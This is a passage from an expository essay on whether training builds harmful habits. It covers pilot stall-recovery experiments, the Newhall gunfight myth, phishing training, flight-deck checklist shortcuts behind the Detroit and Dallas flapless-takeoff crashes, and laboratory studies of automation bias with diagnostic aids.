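| Lowest load during recovery, in g | 0.41, then 0.50 | 0.44, then 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Time pressure felt, from 0 to 100 | 46.5, then 66.3 | 51.5, then 52.8 | 0.014 |

The rise in reaction times does not measure the effect of surprise, because timing began at the stick shaker in the first test and at the gust in the second. The comparison between groups is still fair. If flying past alarms had taught pilots to ignore them, that group should have been slower in the surprise test, but it was 0.13 seconds faster. The published standard errors give a rough 95 percent range for the difference:

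−0.13 ± 2.02 × √(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ −0.13 ± 0.34 seconds.

The true effect could therefore be anything from a speedup of about half a second to a delay of 0.2 seconds, so a long delay is unlikely.

The second measure is how hard pilots pushed the nose down. The load in level flight is 1 g, and a harder push lowers it further. A push also lowers the stall speed, whereas the Colgan captain's pull raised it. A load of 0.50 g briefly cuts the stall speed to about 71 percent of its level-flight value, and 0.39 g cuts it to about 62 percent. Landman and colleagues do not treat the harder push as better or worse, because it adds safety margin but can also be a sign of startle. Pilots who had watched stalls develop may have understood the situation sooner and recovered more smoothly, or they may have hesitated because they had never practised an immediate push. The greater time pressure they reported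 fits the second explanation.

The evidence for the difference in force is also weak. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), the full technical report on the same experiment, includes a third stall test in the analysis, which raises p to 0.058. The experimenters examined many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the report suggests that the few differences in performance arose by chance. The evidence for the difference in time pressure was stronger, with a p of 0.017 across all five flying tests. The report warns that pilots who practise only stalls they start themselves may find a real one overwhelming.

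The published article concludes that letting pilots experience a developing stall is beneficial, even though it means breaking procedure. Its main evidence is a test in which pilots judged whether the aircraft had stalled. Four of the 20 who had responded at once mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall, while none of the other group did. The article gives a p of 0.035 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.11. Elsewhere, it finds advantages in both methods and recommends using both, which fits the data better than calling either one superior.

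Pilots trained to respond at once were also no more likely than the others to push the nose down when the stall alarm went off falsely. A test with a ground-proximity warning was less reassuring. In each group, two pilots pulled up until the stick shaker went off, and one of them then hit the ground. They had just spent half an hour practising stall recovery, but this stall came in the middle of a different emergency.

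The experiment is good evidence that a few exercises past the alarms do not impair an experienced pilot's reactions, but it is much weaker evidence about entrenchment. Pilots with about 17 years of experience flew past the stick shaker only four times, after the experimenters told them to rely on their own company's training in real flights. They took the tests straight afterwards, so the experiment could not detect an effect that builds up over months. With 20 pilots in each group, it also had about a one in four chance of missing a medium-sized effect on reaction time. Drills that taught the same wrong response for years, as some stall courses may have done before the reform, would be a much harsher test of entrenchment.

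### The cartridge cases at Newhall

People who warn about bad training habits often tell the story of James Pence, one of four California Highway Patrol officers killed in a gunfight near Newhall in April 1970. In the story, Pence died while reloading his revolver, and colleagues found the empty cartridge cases in his pocket. Officers had supposedly learned to pocket them on the practice range so that nobody would have to pick them up later. The story fits the warning well because a harmless habit becomes automatic and gets an officer killed when he has no time to think.

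The evidence contradicts the story. Isegoria's *Newhall Massacre* reproduces an account by the firearms writer Massad Ayoob, who reported in 1995 that officials denied it but some officers insisted it was true. In 2012 the researcher Mike Wood showed Ayoob a photograph from the homicide file, in which Pence's six cases lie on the asphalt where he fell. Ayoob then accepted that Pence had dropped them. The California Highway Patrol's *The Newhall Incident* (1970) draws on more than 30 witnesses and considerable physical evidence, but cautions that no exact reconstruction is possible.

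The story may have grown out of a real change in training. A sheriff named Anderson told a writer for Police1, a news site for US police, that after the shooting the Highway Patrol ordered instructors to stop letting officers pocket their cases. The order had nothing to do with what Pence did, but someone apparently invented a reason for it. Lucky Gunner, an ammunition retailer, suggests that people also mixed in an anecdote told by the lawman Bill Jordan.

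The photograph disproves the ending of the story, but officers may still have had the habit. If the Highway Patrol had to forbid pocketing cases, some officers were probably doing it on the range, so training may well have rewarded an action that would waste time in a gunfight. But there is no evidence that an officer did it at Newhall. If Pence had learned to pocket his cases and dropped them under fire, his actions may even be slight evidence against the claim.

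Even if the story were true, it would prove little. Spent cases in Pence's pocket would suggest that he kept the habit under fire, but not that it led to his death, because he might have died even with a faster reload. The story also wouldn't show how many officers with the same training dropped their cases in other gunfights, since nobody tells stories about those officers. To find out how often such a habit survives, an experimenter could have some officers pocket their cases in practice and others drop them, then surprise both groups with a reload under pressure.

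Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same gunfight, that the officers had too little habit. According to Police1's *Debunking the Newhall myths*, Wood argues that they had received decent training in stopping dangerous suspects but did not use it because they had not repeated it enough for it to stick. This is also hard to prove from one event, but it is better documented than the claim about the cartridge cases.

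### Skid courses and phishing tests

Some field studies have found that training did no good or even seemed to do harm. Norway required new drivers to take a course in driving on slippery roads, and Alf Glad's 1988 evaluation found that accidents among young men went up. The course could have entrenched a steering movement that fails on a real road. But drivers who thought they could now handle a skid might also have driven faster on ice and skidded more often.

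Nils Petter Gregersen tested the second explanation in Sweden in 1996. He randomly assigned 53 learner drivers to one of two half-hour lessons. One aimed to make them as good as possible at braking and swerving in an emergency, and the other aimed to show them how limited and unpredictable their skill was. A week later, the first group expected to do better on a driving test, but the two groups performed about equally well. Gregersen did not measure accidents, so the experiment makes overconfidence a plausible explanation for the Norwegian result but does not confirm it.

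Many employers train staff by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and reported in 2022 that these lessons did not make people more resistant to phishing. If anything, employees who received them became more likely to fall for later emails. Some said afterwards that the lesson page made them feel safe or protected by the company. This again suggests false confidence, this time in the employer rather than in themselves.

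A larger experiment that Grant Ho and colleagues published in 2025 found little effect in either direction. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation received ten fake emails. Training lowered the rate at which employees fell for the emails by less than two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the lessons. For some kinds of lesson, people who completed more lessons were more likely to fall for later emails.

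Habit could also play a part in phishing. An employee who clicks on a fake email, sees a harmless page and returns to work has practised clicking without suffering any loss. With enough repetition, the training could reward this unsafe shortcut by teaching employees that bad links do no damage. Neither study distinguished this effect from overconfidence. An employer could test for the difference by asking employees how confident they feel and then sending test emails on both quiet and busy days. Overconfident employees should click even when they have time to think, while those with a clicking habit should click mainly when they are busy.

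## Checklists and the habits they teach

Airline pilots spend about four days a year in the simulator, but those who fly short routes run through their checklists three to ten times a day. That figure comes from *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA. Wiener had testified after a 1987 crash at Detroit that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and searched databases of accidents and incidents. *Cockpit Checklists*, a shorter version from 1993, states that they took no notes during the flights and did not aim to produce statistics, so their work shows which shortcuts pilots take but not how often.

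### Three ways to run a checklist

Before takeoff, pilots extend flaps at the back of the wing, and usually slats at the front, so the wing can lift the aircraft at low speed. Suppose a takeoff needs the flaps at 15 degrees. The pilot moves a lever to 15, a gauge shows whether the flaps have reached that position, and a green light shows that the slats are out.

With a do-list, pilots read each item and then carry it out. For "flaps", the pilot moves the lever and waits for the gauge and the light before going on. Most airlines prefer pilots to set up from memory first and then use the list to check their work. The flaps should already be at 15 when the pilot reaches that item and looks at the lever, gauge and light again. In challenge and response, one pilot reads out "flaps", both look, and the other answers "fifteen". Airlines usually combine this with setting up from memory, which protects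 against a missed item in two ways, because the list repeats the setup and each pilot checks the other.

| Form | A way to shorten the flap item | What the crew loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read, then do | Answer while moving the lever, without waiting for the gauge | The chance to notice that the flaps did not follow the lever |
| Set up from memory, then check | Leave the flaps alone until the checklist, and set them then | The second look |
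| Challenge and response | Answer "fifteen" from memory while the reader looks only at the card | Both pilots' looks |

The first shortcut is hypothetical, but Degani and Wiener saw pilots take shortcuts like the other two. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard the item, especially during a busy approach, and some readers never looked up from the card. Others called out several items at once and got a string of answers back. Some pilots kept the hand movements of the routine but no longer read the card. On some night flights, a pilot took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Other pilots touched the card without taking it from its slot.

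Nearly all the pilots interviewed agreed that the checklist often became automatic, or "sing-song" as some called it. Several seemed to know that their checks were poor. They gave all the answers first and looked at the controls afterwards, or ran through a private list from memory just before takeoff. A crew in a hurry may not have time for these later checks.

Some airlines let one pilot run certain checklists alone. At Republic Airlines, the pilot who was not flying ran the climb checklist this way. In April 1983, a first officer who was new to the MD-82 started this checklist while the flaps were still out, planning to pause partway through. He then had to retract the flaps and change radio frequency, and he later thought he had probably left the pumps for the centre fuel tank switched off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet while that tank still held all the fuel needed to finish the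 flight. The crew restarted them at about 12,000 feet.

### Length, order and wording

One airline's checklist for a short-haul DC-9 had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, and pilots there worried about poor checklist discipline. Two airlines that flew the newer Boeing 757 had lists of 50 and 13 items for the same part of the flight, because they disagreed about how far to rely on the aircraft's computers. Lists tend to grow because lawyers prefer to include doubtful items and managers add an item after a mistake to show they have dealt with it. After two 757s landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle, an FAA inspector had one airline's pilots operate a previously automatic cabin sign by hand and added this step to the landing checklist.

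Degani and Wiener cite a 1983 handbook on nuclear plants by Swain and Guttman, which puts the chance of error at 1 in 100 per item for a list that the user cannot tick off, and 3 in 1,000 for one that the user can. Some older airliners had 76 items to check before the first engine start of the day. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a list of n items would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance of error on each item:

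1 − 0.99<sup>76</sup> ≈ 0.53 for 76 items, and 1 − 0.99<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.12 for 13.

Ticking items off would lower these figures to about 20 and 4 percent. The handbook's estimates are for plant operators, so they apply only roughly to pilots.

Short checklists have a drawback too. Degani and Wiener watched six crews fly the 757 with a checklist short enough to tempt pilots to memorise it, and two of the crews each skipped the in-flight lists on one leg. Both legs were also short, came after a long one and ended the day's flying, and in both cases it was the captain's job to read the list.

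The order of items matters because the longer a crew spends on a list, the more likely someone is to interrupt. If each item carried a 1 percent chance of interruption, a crew would reach the thirtieth item uninterrupted only about 75 percent of the time (0.99<sup>29</sup>). Degani and Wiener therefore want the most critical items first, and want crews to finish the taxi checklist near the gate. In 1969, after a Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps, the NTSB had instead wanted every checklist to remind crews of the critical items immediately before takeoff. But by then the crew is also listening to the controller, watching for landing aircraft and preparing to fly. As a compromise, Degani and Wiener suggest checking the flaps early and again later, along with very few other items that could cause a crash on their own. They concede that this conflicts with keeping lists short.

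Vague checklist answers make it easy for pilots to respond without checking. In one pilot's confidential report to NASA, a tired crew reached the checklist item for the markers that show takeoff speeds. The markers were still set for the previous landing, but they looked normal and the pilot answered "checked and set". The crew noticed the error during the takeoff roll. The pilot suggested that crews read out the number they see, and Degani and Wiener made this one of their guidelines.

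Dismukes and Berman found similar problems on their 60 flights. Pilots who answered "Checked and On" for the hydraulics should have checked both the gauges and the pump switches, but some looked only at the switches. At one airline, the answer "Checked" for pressurisation covered four switches and two gauges. The airline changed the answer during the study to name the switch positions, but the new answer still left out the gauges. Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting the item in two, with a gauge reading as one of the answers, although they recognise that this makes the checklist longer.

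Their study opens with an accident that began with this panel. In August 2005, a Helios Airways crew took off from Cyprus with the pressurisation switched to manual. The pilots had missed the setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They mistook the warning that followed for a different one and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. This account doesn't show whether the pilots answered the checklists without looking or looked and saw what they expected.

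Answering a checklist item with a number helps most when the number changes from flight to flight. A pilot has to read the gauge to state the fuel quantity, but can give the usual flap setting from habit. One crew worked out that the heat and the aircraft's weight called for flaps 5 rather than their usual flaps 1. Both pilots agreed, but they then set flaps 1 and confirmed that setting on the checklist. One of them noticed the mistake halfway down the takeoff roll.

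### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman gave frequencies, which Degani and Wiener did not. Berman recorded every deviation from procedure he could see, however small, and whether anyone caught it.

| Kind of deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6% |
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
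| All | 899 | 18% |

The most common checklist deviation, which Berman saw 48 times, was using the list as a do-list instead of first doing the setup from memory. This removes the second check and can also leave steps undone. At one airline, the setup for descent included scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings, but the checklist did not, so a pilot who went straight to the list never did the scan. Next came the 43 answers that pilots gave without looking properly, and 42 items that they left out, cut short or answered in the wrong words. The rest were lists called for at a bad time (31), run from memory (17) or not called for at all (13). In 10 of those 13 cases, the other pilot suggested running the list.

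Crews caught errors with visible results much more often than missing checks. They corrected 14 of 18 mistakes on the panel that controls the autopilot, but only 1 of the 48 skipped setups and 1 of the 113 omitted verifications. Omitted checks are harder to notice because, unlike a wrong altitude, they leave nothing on display. Rank also mattered. When first officers were flying, captains corrected 28 percent of their deviations, but first officers corrected only 12 percent of captains' deviations. First officers may have noticed fewer or been less willing to speak up.

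Earlier studies found higher rates of correction than Dismukes and Berman did, 36 percent in an audit of airline flights and 63 percent in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman think their rate is lower partly because Berman recorded trivial deviations that other observers would ignore. They also think simulators do not fully reproduce the pressures of a working flight. If so, an airline that judged its crews' checking by simulator sessions would overestimate how well they check on working flights.

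Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of 518 deviations. Most had no visible effect, but 12 led to further errors and 44 left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct. Even a serious deviation could end well. On 11 of the 60 flights, the aircraft came in to land with its speed, height, engine power or flaps outside the airline's limits. Eight of those crews continued past the point where the rules required them to break off the approach, and all eight got the aircraft within limits before touching down, one only at 200 feet. Dismukes and Berman warn that a few such successes on long runways can distort a pilot's judgment of the risk on a short one.

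They offer several explanations for why pilots answer checklist items without looking properly. The pilot may be answering from memory, having set the switch only moments before. Written procedures often do not make clear whether the pilot must look again, and some items, such as whether the ground crew has removed its equipment, can only be answered from memory. But memory can mislead, because a pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights may confuse setting it for this flight with setting it a few hours ago. A pilot may also look at the switch and see it in the expected position when it is not. This is more likely with a quick glance, and they put the minimum time needed to take in an item at about 0.3 seconds. They also suggest that checking habits slowly erode.

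Dismukes and Berman inferred these causes and did not try to separate deliberate deviations from accidental ones. In their study, pilots in their first year in a particular seat and aircraft type made about as many deviations as those who had been there longer, although they should have made fewer if checking eroded slowly with time in the job. But these airlines hired only experienced pilots, who could have brought old habits with them, and only 20 of the 109 observations were of first-year pilots.

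Whether the pilots had flown together before made more difference. Crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for other crews. Only eight flights had such crews, and the difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that some of the deviations came from how the two pilots worked together rather than from either pilot's habits.

### Taking off without flaps

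Forgetting to set the flaps before takeoff is especially dangerous because the aircraft taxis just as well without them. Pilots who forget them before landing soon feel the difference in speed and handling. Degani and Wiener searched NASA's confidential reports from 1983 to 1989 and found none from an airline or military transport crew that had landed without flaps. Reporting is voluntary, so such landings may still have happened, but the same files contained several cases of crews who started a takeoff with the wrong flap setting.

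On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. It hit a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. A four-year-old girl was the only survivor. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist.

The report describes repeated interruptions during the taxi. Controllers had just switched to different runways, and the crew's takeoff figures were for the old ones. The first officer listened to a new recording of airport information and looked up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shortest runway. He missed an instruction to change radio frequency, the captain missed a turn, and a controller had to give them a new route. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist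 within a minute or two of starting to move. By the time this crew had dealt with everything else, the aircraft was past the part of the airport where they would normally have started it.

The captain was supposed to call for each checklist, and the first officer was supposed to prompt him if he did not. After the first checklist, the captain did not call for the others and the first officer did not prompt him. The first officer read items without being asked and carried out some of the captain's actions himself. He may have put off setting the flaps until he knew which runway they would use, but the NTSB could not establish why he never set them.

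Without flaps set, the crew should have heard a horn and then a recorded voice naming the problem, according to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*. The cockpit recording contains no such warning because the system had no electrical power, and investigators never determined why. The system had apparently worked about two hours earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), a pilot riding in the cockpit reported hearing "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft taxied in at its previous stop.

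Two other Northwest pilots watched the takeoff and wrongly recalled that the flaps were out. One was in the aircraft directly behind and remembered them as extended, "which is normal", but could not give the angle. The other was about 150 feet from the runway. They may have seen what they expected to see, as a pilot can when checking a switch, or they may have filled in their memories afterwards to match.

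The crew of flight 255 never ran the checklist that included the flaps, but the crew of Delta Air Lines flight 1141 ran theirs and gave a false answer. Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, also with its flaps and slats not extended, and 14 people died. On the cockpit recording, the second officer reads out "flaps" and the first officer answers "fifteen, fifteen, green light", which would have been the correct answer for the lever, the gauge and the slat light if the flaps had been set. The answer came less than a second after the call, which left little time to look at any of them.

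The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989) describes how the crew came to be rushed. Facing a delay, the captain had shut down one of the three engines to save fuel. He ordered a restart when the aircraft was fourth in line, but the controller then moved it ahead of the others and onto the runway, and cleared it for takeoff 39 seconds later. Delta's checklist put the flap check after the delayed engine start, so shutting down the engine had pushed that check into the last rushed moments. The pilots had also spent 13 minutes chatting with a flight attendant shortly before takeoff, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported was against federal rules. The takeoff warning failed on this aircraft too.

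In 2008 a Spanair MD-82, the same type as the Northwest aircraft, crashed when its crew tried to take off without setting the flaps. Dismukes and Berman cite that accident as one reason for their study, along with many reports from crews who had abandoned a takeoff because of a warning that a critical control was not set. Crews therefore miss such items more often than the accident record shows, but the warning usually alerts them in time. At Detroit and Dallas the alarm had failed, so the crews heard no warning, just as they would have in a correctly set aircraft.

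### Design, time pressure or training?

When many pilots shorten the same item in the same way, the design of the checklist is a likely cause. Dismukes and Berman saw most crews at one airline do each item on the descent checklist as they read it, although the manual told them to set up from memory first. Another checklist repeated nearly every item of the setup before it, so doing both must have seemed pointless. Crews also missed or delayed the call "one thousand feet to go" on about a third of occasions. They had only a few seconds to make it, and a chime was about to give them the same information. Dismukes and Berman think urging pilots to try harder is unlikely to change these habits much.

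Sometimes the procedure itself leads crews to omit a step. One captain reported to NASA that a competitor had bought his airline and replaced its checklists. His old airline had a separate checklist for taxiing on one engine, which made sure that the crew set the flaps. The new owner had no such checklist and did not allow crews to finish the taxi checklist until both engines were running. The captain shut down one engine to save fuel in a long queue, never returned to the taxi checklist, and began his takeoff without flaps. The warning sounded. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9* notes that Northwest had bought Republic a year before the Detroit crash, but this does not show that the merger contributed to the crash.

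Time pressure is harder to measure. Degani and Wiener argue that airlines' drive to save fuel and leave on time makes crews rush their checks. They compare this pressure with that on the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, where a manager's memo had urged staff to "put pressure on the first officer" if he was too slow. An NTSB study of airline accidents attributed to crews found that 55 percent of the flights were running late, a much higher share than among flights without accidents. Yet Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations on the 15 late flights in their sample. That is a small sample, and lateness is a crude measure of hurry because a crew that leaves on time may have rushed to do so. The two results are also compatible, since hurry could make a missed check more dangerous without making it more common.

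The evidence that formal training taught these shortcuts is weaker. The NTSB named Delta's slowness in changing its checklists, training and crew checks after a merger and rapid growth as a contributing factor in the Dallas crash. This suggests that Delta failed to correct poor practice, not that its training created it. Delta's tests had not revealed a problem with the captain. He passed a simulator check a month before the accident, with a performance the instructor described as "text book", and a check on a working flight three weeks before the accident. He may have been careful normally, or only when someone was grading him.

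Dismukes and Berman suspect that such tests miss a lot, because observers who are not grading anyone typically find more problems with checklists than examiners do. Pilots also notice what examiners care about. If an examiner comments on a late departure but not on a pilot's failure to look at an item, pilots will conclude that looking matters less than leaving on time. Training courses teach pilots how to run a checklist but seldom explain why a skilled pilot can look straight at a wrong setting and miss it.

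### What might help

The first officer's response on flight 1141, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light," already named each setting, as Degani and Wiener recommend. He could still say it without looking, so better wording would not have prevented the crash. Degani and Wiener also advise pilots to touch or point at each control, which may help more because it guides the eye and the other pilot can see it. Dismukes and Berman similarly recommend that when the autopilot's target altitude is changed, one pilot point to the new number and the other confirm it aloud. They admired a first officer who pointed at each overhead switch as he called it out. But pointing can also become a habit that pilots perform without looking, just as they can touch the checklist card without reading it.

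They also want pilots to run checklists slowly, because speed lets pilots answer an item before they have looked at it, even though a fast, fluent checklist feels skillful. They advise pilots who are interrupted to pause and decide when to return to the task. Some captains begin a flight by telling the first officer to expect mistakes from them and to point out any they make, which makes it easier for a junior pilot to speak up.

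Dismukes and Berman propose training pilots with simulator faults that only a careful check would reveal, and with sessions in which an instructor privately asks one pilot to make an error for the other to catch. Eye trackers could show whether a pilot looked at an item long enough to read it. These measures would give pilots the feedback that ordinary flights rarely provide. Two airlines had already replaced the traditional check flight with one that focuses on checklists and monitoring, but Dismukes and Berman give no results from it. They acknowledge that few studies have tested the assumptions behind existing checklists, let alone the remedies.

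In a 1982 simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener describe, crews made significantly fewer errors with a computer-based checklist than with a paper one, but took longer. The experimenters expected training or a better keyboard to remove the delay. Dismukes and Berman could not compare the two types in service because only one of their 60 flights had an electronic checklist.

The more advanced kind of electronic checklist detects whether the crew has set an item and shows set and unset items in different colours, so pilots can go straight to whatever is outstanding. It cannot sense every item, and pilots who trust it may become careless when setting up the aircraft beforehand. The alarms at Detroit and Dallas stayed silent both when all was well and when they had failed. The checklist can avoid this problem if engineers design it so that an item turns green only when a working sensor confirms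 it. A dead sensor will then leave the item unfinished on the screen, giving the crew a reason to look at the flaps.

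## Training people to check automated aids

An electronic checklist shows a pilot whether a switch is set, while a decision aid tells the operator that something is wrong, what the fault is and often what to do about it. The operator's job then shifts from running the machine to checking the aid's advice, and the tempting shortcut is to accept that advice without looking at the evidence.

Operators make an omission error when they miss a fault because an automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice. Psychologists count both as automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Complacency, which means checking an aid less often than its reliability warrants, does no harm as long as the aid is right.

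### How to measure a missing check

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology designed an experiment to record whether people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within limits until a valve leaked or a sensor failed. An aid called AFIRA then raised an alarm and named the fault. The screen hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm the diagnosis until the student clicked on them, and then showed them for only ten seconds. The researchers recorded every click. The students also had to log a reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

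Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared each student's clicks with a list of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis:

verification score = needed readings viewed ÷ needed readings.

Complacency about diagnoses is 1 minus the score. A student who views three of four needed readings scores 0.75 and so has a complacency of 0.25. The experimenters measured complacency about alarms differently, because the aid gives no diagnosis to verify when it raises no alarm. They counted how many readings students called up per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was reporting nothing wrong.

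The score sets a stricter standard than the usual definition of complacency, since skipping a check can be reasonable if the aid seldom errs. A check is worth making when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. The experiments put no figure on L or c, so a score below 1 does not prove poor judgment. But the experimenters had warned the students to cross-check the aid, so the score does show how fully they did so.

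### Better on average, worse when the aid fails

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for students without it.

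In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) taught 56 students to diagnose faults by themselves, then gave 42 of them one of three versions of a diagnostic aid called AFIRA. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Many of the aided students had therefore learned the necessary skill but did not apply it.

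On the 18 other faults, however, the aided students were right almost every time, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. An unaided student would on average make about

0.09 × 18 + 0.07 ≈ 1.7

wrong diagnoses over the 19 faults, and an aided student about 0.4. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how serious the faults are that the aid gets wrong.

### Practice with an aid that fails

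Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether students who had seen the aid fail in training would check it more. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow instructions. All spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand, and on another day they learned to use AFIRA. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail. For about half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the rest, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the misses.

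Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings viewed per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

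Although the experiment was small, practice with missed alarms made a large difference to how students handled the first missed fault. The percentages correspond to 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. A warning alone was clearly not enough for most students, and because every student received one, the experiment cannot show whether it helped at all. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had nearly caught up, presumably because they had now seen the aid fail. In a real plant, the first failure operators see might cause an accident.

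Practice with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how thoroughly students checked diagnoses. Both groups viewed about 60 percent of the readings needed to check them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of students followed it, and the proportion was almost the same in each group. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had viewed 89 percent of the needed readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who did not. Students who failed to notice a missed alarm were no more likely than others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

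Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which the Berlin group tried the reverse. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that practice protects against the kind of failure practised, so training should include a failure of every function the aid performs.

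That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. With 11 or 12 students in a group, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected, and the finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis. The conclusion is more credible because both experiments support it, despite approaching the question from opposite directions.

Bahner and colleagues regard this narrowness as desirable, because people should trust each function as much as it deserves, and a missed alarm is little reason to doubt a diagnosis. But it makes training harder, because trainers have to know in advance how an aid can fail, and Bainbridge's objection that nobody can simulate an unknown fault applies to aids as much as to plants. The failures in these drills were also frequent. An operator whose aid fails once in several thousand uses, rather than twice in ten, may gradually go back to not checking it.

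### How long one failure lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether the effect of a single failure of the aid wears off. The 2012 article reports the same experiment at greater length. All 88 students were told that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it, but during practice it was always right. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters announced a longer session than they planned to run so that the students could not anticipate the end.

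Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.03 by the published test and about 0.05 by Fisher's exact test. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it rests on a difference of seven people.

The records of checking add some support. In the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure viewed 97.4 percent of the needed readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, and the gap lasted for the whole two hours. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered as the correct diagnoses accumulated, but they went on checking almost everything. An employer who asked operators how much they trusted an aid could therefore be misled about how well they checked it.

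These experiments give no general figure for how often people follow wrong advice. The same laboratory ran all three with similar students and a similar task, but the rate was about 20 percent among students in this experiment who had not seen the aid fail, 43 percent in the experiment with three versions of the aid, and 74 percent in the experiment on missed alarms.

### Checks that people make without seeing

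Viewing more readings would not have prevented all of these errors. In the experiment with three versions of AFIRA, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had viewed every reading needed to expose it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed the diagnosis kept to their usual pace, as if the readings had agreed with the aid.

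In the 88-student experiment, researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided about the last diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had followed the aid, six had left out a needed reading. The other five had viewed everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall the readings they had checked.

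Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Like the pilots who touched the checklist card without reading it, the students made the movement that belongs to the check without fulfilling its purpose. The computer recorded the students' movement, which is more direct evidence than an observer's guess about where a pilot was looking. But this evidence comes from very few people, and some of them may have read the number correctly and then misremembered it to match their decision.

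A person can therefore get a perfect verification score without checking anything. An instructor who counts clicks or watches for a pointing finger would pass that person. A better test is to give the trainee a wrong diagnosis and see whether they reject it.

### Telling people about the errors

Explaining automation bias is easier than building failures into a simulator. Skitka's NASA report describes a test of such explanations with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same joystick task, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directions. The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's directions, and others that they must. They told the remaining students to verify every direction, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The word "Verify" appeared beside every direction for half the students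 in each condition.

| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Neither the word on the screen nor a second crew member significantly affected either kind of error. Nothing the experimenters tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

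Accounts of this research conflict. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), a journal article, states that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while a 1998 conference abstract states that it reduced omission errors among students. The NASA report supports the journal article and is the better guide because it gives the design and the averages. Unless the abstract describes a different group of students, it probably reverses the two kinds of error.

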